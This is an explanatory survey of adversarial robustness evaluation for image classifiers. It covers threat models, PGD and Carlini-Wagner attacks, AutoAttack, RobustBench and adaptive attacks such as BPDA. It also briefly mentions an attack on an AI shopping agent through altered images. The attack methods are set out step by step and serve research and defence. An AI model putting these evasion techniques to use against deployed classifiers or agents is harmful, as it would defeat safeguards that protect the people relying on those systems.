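# Evaluating adversarial robustness: white-box and black-box attacks, certified bounds and physical patches

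## What a robustness figure states

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving right answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". A picture altered to make the classifier get it wrong is called an adversarial example, and the alteration can be too slight for a person comparing the two versions to notice. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, rain or a noisy signal.

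A robustness test usually produces a percentage, such as a robust accuracy of 70%. That number depends on which alterations the tester allowed and on whether the tester searched for failures or proved that there were none. For the same classifier, a search can yield 70% and a proof 45%, with no mistake in either.

The weakness is older than deep learning. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In a survey of twenty years of research, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) warn against the common habit of dating the field from 2014. For images the key year is 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute the alterations. In *Evasion attacks against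 machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first released in 2013) took a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s and changed a 3 in small steps until the classifier labelled it a 7. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They produced one for each image they tried in every network they studied.

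### Why many tiny changes add up

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple operations that use numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

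The simplest classifier has a single score, a weighted sum of the inputs: s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may move each of the 3,072 values by at most 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.031. To push the score up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each move adds only 0.01 × 0.031, about 0.0003. But no two moves cancel, and the total is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. A picture that scored −0.9, a fairly clear dog, is now a cat. (Values already close to 0 or 1 have less room to move, so on a real picture the gain is somewhat smaller.)

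Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Szegedy and colleagues measured this difference on a small network for handwritten digits. Computed changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel raised its error rate on the training images to 100%, while random noise of size 0.1 produced an error rate of 0%.

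Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the argument in general form. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a largest change of ε, the score moves by ε·m·n. The more inputs there are, the further it moves, although no single input changes by more than before. They tried it on a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%; changes of up to 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. For neural networks they used the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the effect of each input value on the model's error, and moved every value by ε in the harmful direction. One such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits. (Projected gradient descent, now a standard attack, repeats the step many times.)

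Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding exactly where a network's response bends along a straight line between two images, and reports more bends on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction. The linear account predicts the opposite. The weighted sum still shows that a large number of inputs is enough to cause the vulnerability, but it isn't a full account of what happens inside a deep network.

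### The threat model

A robustness figure holds for one threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute it by replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat.

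*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes two attacker goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than the correct one, y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns a particular wrong label, y\*, that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, but getting a classifier to mislabel a stop sign as anything else may be much easier than getting it to return a speed limit of 80, so success rates for the two goals are not comparable.

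The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2e2025, March 2025, still the current edition) classifies attackers' knowledge on a range from white-box through grey-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify it with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

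A black-box attacker has no such access, but may be able to send the model pictures and see its outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and recording how the scores change. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't estimate the gradient this way. One method instead starts from a picture that the model already mislabels and moves it along the boundary between right and wrong labels, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong, to find a version close to the original picture. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

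An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial examples on a surrogate model they control and then trying them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this among six digit classifiers. Examples built to fool one model every time produced error rates from 2% to 87.1% on the others. Biggio and colleagues tried a surrogate on detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained it on only 100 files, labelled with the target's own outputs, and evaded the target almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge did.

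A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, since a white-box attacker could submit the same images. Withstanding one particular white-box attack doesn't give the same guarantee. Some defences make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A white-box attack that uses gradients can then fail even though a black-box attack that only queries the model succeeds.

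### Measuring the size of a change

The last part of the threat model is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an image that the attacker may use. This is usually every valid image within a distance ε of the original, measured by one of the Lp norms. Let δ be the list of changes, one per colour value.

- L∞ is the largest single change in δ.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
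- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all.

The norms rank the same alterations very differently. The table shows this for the 32 by 32 colour picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It also lists the most that each alteration could change the score of the linear classifier above.

| Alteration | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 | Shift in linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
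| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 | 0.96 |
| One value by the full range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A 5 by 5 pixel square, all values by the full range | 1 | 8.66 | 75 | 75 | 0.75 |

An L∞ limit of 8/255 permits the first alteration and forbids the other two, while an L0 limit of 100 forbids the first and permits the others. The value of ε also doesn't show how much an attacker can change a picture unless the norm is given. With ε = 0.5 in L2, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 2 brightness levels. With ε = 0.5 in L∞, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey image, which no classifier could label correctly for all the original pictures.

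Scales also vary. Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels (an L1 limit) on digit images of 784 pixels. This is an average of about 6 levels per pixel, or enough to turn just under 20 pixels from black to white.

Evaluators keep ε small because they assume that a small change leaves the true label the same. For example, a picture of a dog still shows a dog after each pixel value changes by up to 8/255. Researchers dispute whether a norm is the right way to set this limit, but Carlini and colleagues hold that a model that fails under a norm limit will almost certainly also fail against more realistic attackers.

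### One quantity, two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right in every version the perturbation set permits. These versions include the unaltered image, so an image misclassified without any alteration counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

Testing every permitted version of a picture is infeasible. If each of its 3,072 values may move up or down by as many as 8 whole levels, the number of permitted versions has 3,780 digits. Random sampling is no substitute, because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials of that system have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

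The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The classifier is right as long as the margin is above zero, so an image is robust if the smallest margin anywhere in its perturbation set is above zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) define the problem this way in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* and note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in all cases. Testers bound the minimum from above and below.

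An attack searches for a version with a low margin, and the true minimum is at most the margin it finds. If that margin is below zero, the tester has an adversarial example, which proves that the image is vulnerable. If it is above zero, the search may have missed a lower one. A verifier, a program that computes guarantees, calculates a value that the margin cannot fall below. If this floor is above zero, the image is safe against every attack in the set, including those not yet invented. But to save time, most verifiers overestimate what the permitted changes could do, so their floor may be lower than the true minimum. For example, if the best attack on an image reaches a margin of +0.3 and the verifier guarantees only −0.2, the image is undecided.

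Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images (the numbers are invented). An attack breaks 30 of them, counting those the classifier got wrong unaltered. A verifier proves 45 safe, and the other 25 are undecided. A tester who ran only the attack would report an empirical robust accuracy of 70%, while one who ran only the verifier would report a certified accuracy of 45%. The true robust accuracy is somewhere from 45% to 70%. A stronger attack might break 10 of the undecided images and bring the upper figure down to 60%. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes how better attacks normally lower the reported accuracy and tighten the bound in this way. If a better verifier then proved the remaining 15 images safe, both figures would be 60%, which would be the exact robust accuracy.

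The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs sometimes meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Their method can decide any image given enough time, but under a time limit it too leaves some undecided.

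For larger networks, a gap usually remains between the accuracy measured under attack, which can only be too high, and the certified accuracy, which can only be too low (though some certificates are statistical and carry a small stated chance of error). It is easy to overlook the underestimate in certified accuracy when comparing models. Melis and colleagues point out that adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples, tends to produce networks that resist attacks well but are hard to verify. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier handles it badly.

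Comparing the empirical figure with the certified one also helps check the work for errors. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports an empirical figure above the certified one at every size of change tested. An empirical figure below the certified one would have meant an error in the proofs or the code.

Some evaluations instead report a distance, the size of the smallest change that causes a mistake, averaged over the test images. The two measures are closely related, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose smallest harmful change is larger than ε. However, readers cannot tell from an average distance how many images are very easy to break, or from a single robust accuracy how the classifier performs just beyond ε.

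### Digital and physical attacks

All of this assumes that the attacker controls the exact values the classifier receives. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often make this assumption without stating it. It fits a digital attack, where someone edits an image file and uploads it. Such an attacker need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients.

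In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene before the camera records it, for instance with stickers on a road sign or a printed pair of spectacle frames. Distance, viewing angle, light and the limits of the camera all affect the values that the classifier receives. A pattern that changes pixels by only 8 brightness levels may be lost in the photograph, so physical attacks tend to use bold changes confined to a small area. Every photograph of the altered object produces a different input, and there is usually no ε or list of permitted images over which to prove a bound. Testers instead count successes under conditions that they choose. If a stickered sign defeats a classifier in 80 of 100 photographs, the 80% success rate applies to those distances, that weather and that camera, and another tester with the same sign could well get a different rate.

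## Gradient attacks and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

The most widely used robustness test uses pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each shows one of ten things, such as a frog, a truck or an aeroplane. Developers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. The attacker has full access to the network, may change every colour value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. An ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of the test pictures when they are unaltered and none of them under attack.

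### From one step to many

The attacker uses the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a picture x with the correct label y. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to y. This loss rises as p_y falls, so the attacker looks for the permitted change δ to x that raises it most.

For very small changes the loss L is almost a weighted sum:

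L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Here g is the gradient. As with the linear classifier earlier, the attacker gains most by moving every colour value by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that needs only one gradient computation. When they tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the error rate was 87.15%, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

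In a deep network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, it works like this:

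1. Shift every colour value by a random amount between −8 and +8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every value by a fixed step, say 2 levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: return any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then restart from a new random shift.

A colour value of 100 in the original picture can change to anything from 92 to 108. If the random shift puts it at 105, two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. The picture counts as broken if any run produces a wrong label.

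Mądry and colleagues measured how much the extra steps matter on a network they had trained to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

They also checked whether PGD was missing much stronger adversarial examples. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. This has held up fairly well for their own network, since the stronger attacks described below lowered its accuracy by only about three more points, but plain PGD fails badly on some other networks.

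### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is what the attacker looks for, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on attacked pictures. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut by showing that, at the worst permitted δ, a small weight change that lowers the loss on that altered picture also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

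Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM examples. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, FGSM produces such a narrow range of alterations that a network can fit those alone, which leaves it with no resistance to PGD, so the training attack has to be strong. The network also has to be large. Some small networks trained against PGD returned the same class for every picture, and for CIFAR-10 the team made the layers ten times wider.

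### Looking for the smallest change

PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the error. An attacker can also do the reverse and look for the smallest change that causes an error. The best-known attack of this kind is the one that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016. In outline, it minimises

size of δ + c · max(z_y − z_w, 0)

where z_y − z_w is the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest wrong one. While the correct label leads, the second term pushes the scores together. Once a wrong label takes over, that term is zero and only the size of the change still counts. The constant c sets the balance. If it is too small, the attack stops before the label changes, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker searches for a good value. The result is a distance for each picture.

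For the 8/255 test, evaluators often take only the score difference from the Carlini-Wagner attack and use PGD to optimize it in place of the cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues did this with 30 steps and measured 46.8% accuracy, close to the 45.8% under ordinary PGD. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 500 steps each on one adversarially trained network, with the same perturbation limit. Both attacks succeeded on the same 54.71% of the test images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and Carlini-Wagner alone on another 1.57%.

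### How a weak attack inflates the score

An attack can only set an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a badly configured one makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to the attack's loss function and step size.

The trouble with the cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a network's scores for a picture are 4 for the correct label, 2 for the runner-up and 1 for the next. Multiply all the network's scores by 100, and it returns the same label as before for every possible picture. But the probability of the runner-up is now about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that networks normally use, and the computer stores it as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

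(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum over wrong labels of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

When p_y is stored as 1 and every other probability as 0, the gradient is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a published network whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the network's decisions.

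The cross-entropy also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues give an example with two altered versions of one picture. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong label has 20%, so the network is still right. In the second, the correct label has 35% but one wrong label has 57%, so the network is wrong. The cross-entropy is higher for the first version (1.20 against 1.06), so an attacker who maximises it would choose that version even though it doesn't fool the network. Liu and colleagues found such cases in 1.5% to 3% of images.

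Step size matters because large steps can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss, while very small ones may not get far from the start. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Except at the smallest sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and at every size it stayed below the loss their own method reached. A large number of steps is therefore weak evidence of a strong attack, and a test with 1,000 steps may be hardly any harder than one with 50.

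### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so that a tester has nothing to tune. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and with 100 steps to spend it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

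- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best picture found so far. The early steps search widely among the permitted pictures, and the later ones refine the best one found. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

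One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (logits are the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 4, 2 and 1 this is −2/3, and for 400, 200 and 100 it is still −2/3. The Carlini-Wagner difference would grow from 2 to 200. DLR is positive only when the label is wrong.

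AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at each of the nine wrong labels in turn. An untargeted attack tends to follow whichever wrong label scores highest and can miss another that is easier to reach. On one network, the targeted form lowered accuracy to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted form.

The choice of loss made more difference than the step rule. Across 43 networks, well-tuned ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss.

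The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest successful change, as Carlini and Wagner's does, but has no constant to tune. Let m be the correct label's score minus the score of a chosen wrong label, and h the gradient of m with respect to the picture's colour values. If the scores were linear, the smallest L∞ change that brings m to zero would move every colour value by m / (|h₁| + |h₂| + …). FAB moves to this estimated boundary, recomputes the estimate there and repeats, while staying close to the original picture. Because it uses the gradients of the scores, it still works when the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. The fourth attack, the Square Attack, uses only the network's scores and no gradients.

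An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Mądry and colleagues' network and three defences from 2019 and 2020 under each attack. For level-set control and k-winners-take-all, ε was 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
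| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Level-set control | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

No single attack would have been enough. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss barely lowered the level-set network's accuracy, while FAB halved it. On k-winners-take-all, FAB did not fool the network on any images, but the Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%. When a gradient-free attack does so much better than gradient-based ones, gradient masking is the likely reason. Bilateral adversarial training kept 59.09% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, very close to the 58.6% its developers had reported, which suggests that their own test had the same weakness.

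Croce and Hein tested 49 networks of this kind, including some for other image collections and limits. AutoAttack's figure was lower than the published one for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, and a more specialised attack may find more failures.

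### RobustBench

Comparable figures made a ranking possible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard on which the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying developers' results. To keep the test reliable, they accept only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. A network that rounds its inputs, for instance, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which leaves the attacker with weaker methods.
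- The same picture always produces the same output. If the network uses random numbers, its gradients are noisy, and a picture may pass on one run and fail on the next.
- The network does not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies, since computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

The maintainers accept that these rules could exclude a sound defence. They argue that most defences that break the rules make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test yet works for them. AutoAttack prints a warning when its result may be unreliable, and if an outside attack finds a lower robust accuracy for a model, the leaderboard uses that figure. In March 2021 an additional attack lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%.

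RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early version of the website, gives the ranking from late 2020. An undefended network scored 0%, Mądry and colleagues' network 44.04%, and the best network 65.87%. Four published defences scored below 2%. The best network trained without additional images reached only 57.14%, so much of the progress came from those images.

The record rose to 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then reached 74%. The latest leader on record is MeanSparse, also from 2024, with 75.28%. It adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still listed it first in July 2026 among 98 networks, none newer than 2024.

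Networks this robust lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. MeanSparse classifies 93.6% of them correctly, 5.9 points below the best network trained without regard to attacks. Bunzel also compared the networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found that they were 7.6 points less accurate on average.

Two papers from 2026 report higher figures than MeanSparse, but neither is a record on the same terms. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network of simulated oscillators without adversarial training. It kept an accuracy of 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. The team used this version because the oscillators start in random states, which RobustBench's rules exclude, and they warn against comparing the result with leaderboard scores. Such defences call for caution because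 in seven of nine tests on earlier randomised networks, Croce and Hein's attacks lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points, in one case from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a final stage to Bartoldson and colleagues' network and raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. This stage compares each image with class averages that depend partly on the other images in the same batch. A slight change to one image can make these averages jump, which disrupts gradient attacks. Wang therefore computed most of the attacks on smoother stand-in models, so the 76.4% figure depends on how well those models represent the real network.

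### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could close the rest of the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, made by image generators of differing quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better images lower E and change B. A trainer can use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more data. With high-quality images, the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.56 and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.43, so the two should increase at similar rates. With the worst generator, the exponents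 were 0.73 and 0.27, because adding bad images helps little.

Earlier record holders had not divided their computation this way. By following the formula, the team matched the previous best method's robustness with 20% less training computation. Training their 74% network took more computation, with 300 million artificial images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Adversarial training accounts for much of this, because running a ten-step attack on every image multiplies the computation in each round of training by about nine.

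Further gains from scale alone look out of reach. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the team's estimate of human performance on the same attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is around a billion times the computing used for the 74% network, and no fitted curve is reliable when extended that far. The networks also all came from one family and were trained with one recipe. The estimate is best read as a case against simply enlarging today's method, and the team call for more efficient training and better designs.

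### Faulty attack code and a stronger attack

A leaderboard score depends on the attack software as well as on the network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Every attack had the same limit on network evaluations and gradient computations. For each network, the team plotted the accuracy left by each attack at every ε, combined the lowest values into a single curve, and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the best known result at every ε, though an untested attack could still do better.

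Auto-PGD was among the best attacks, but only in some versions. On CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who tested a network with the weaker version would report a higher robust accuracy than the leaderboard would show, and the paper would still call the attack Auto-PGD.

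Attacks also continue to improve. Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to address the problem that an image can have a high loss and still be classified correctly. SDM first lowers the probability of the correct label. In later stages it also lowers the probabilities of the wrong labels ranked second, third and so on, which shifts that probability to the top-ranked wrong label. The researchers tested it on eight networks they had trained themselves, four on CIFAR-10 and four on a similar dataset with 100 classes. On average, SDM alone got 0.25 percentage points fewer images misclassified than the full AutoAttack, using 15% to 20% of the computation. When SDM replaced Auto-PGD within AutoAttack, the new version got 0.41 points more images misclassified than the original.

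If leaderboard networks behave like those eight, the stronger combination would lower their scores by less than one percentage point. RobustBench doesn't list certified accuracy beside these scores because, as Croce and colleagues note, the robustness that can be proved is often much lower than a network's true robustness.

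## Defences broken by tailored attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence, whereas AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network. The attacker reads the defence's paper and code, works out why standard attacks fail, and builds one that works. Researchers have re-tested published defences this way for years and usually found them less robust than claimed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

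In the best-known re-test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. The team cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

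### How defences mask gradients

Athalye and colleagues found three kinds of masking and gave an answer to each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or causes numerical errors. The attacker computes the gradient with a smooth approximation of that step.
- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run, because the defence uses random numbers. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
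- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, because the picture passes through a very long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the chain.

One randomised defence switched off parts of the network at random. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten runs at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had thought that attacking over a wide range of these changes was computationally impossible, but such an attack lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

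Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, searches the pictures an image generator can produce for the one closest to the input, and classifies that picture instead. The search takes many steps, so a gradient through all of it is of little use. But an ideal search would return any picture the generator can produce unchanged, so an attacker could look for adversarial examples among those pictures using only the gradient through the generator. Athalye and colleagues found such examples, but the real search is imperfect and altered them enough to spoil the attack. A second attack, which approximated the search, succeeded on 45% of images, leaving the defence with 55% accuracy.

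### Approximating a step on the backward pass

The approximation technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the scores from the picture, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of the operations from the loss back to the picture. A single operation with a slope of zero therefore makes the whole gradient zero. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces that operation with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass only.

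Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A value of 0.66 becomes 0.7, and still does after a tiny change, so the rounding step has a slope of zero. But rounding changes the value very little, so on the backward pass the attacker can treat it as leaving the value unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. If the loss has a slope of −2 at the rounded value of 0.7, the attacker uses −2 as the slope at 0.66 and lowers the value to increase the loss.

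With steps of 2/255, the first step lowers the pixel value from 0.66 to 0.652, which still rounds to 0.7. The second lowers it to 0.644, which rounds to 0.6. The attacker has changed the original value by only 0.016, but the value the network receives falls by 0.1 and the loss rises by about 0.2. The approximate gradient is inexact, so the attack may need more steps than usual, but it points in the right direction often enough for the attack to work.

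Athalye and colleagues used this method against rounding and JPEG compression, two of five image transformations proposed in one ICLR paper. The strongest had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. BPDA, combined with averaging where the transformation was random, reduced that to 0%, and attackers could make the model output any wrong label they chose every time.

They also attacked thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at an L∞ limit of 0.031. The attack replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker, probably because the developers had trained it against an attack that the encoding already blocked.

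Developers still test transformations like these. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a test of an AI agent on web-shop pages whose images an attacker had altered. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. The test had only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

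### Thirteen defences that had already passed adaptive tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that developers tested a third of new defences against adaptive attacks in 2018 and nearly all new ones by 2020. The team chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. The developers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

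Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others had left out a type of attack. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the scores jump. Between jumps, the gradient is almost useless for predicting the scores further away. The developers had run gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, but no attack that queries the network itself.

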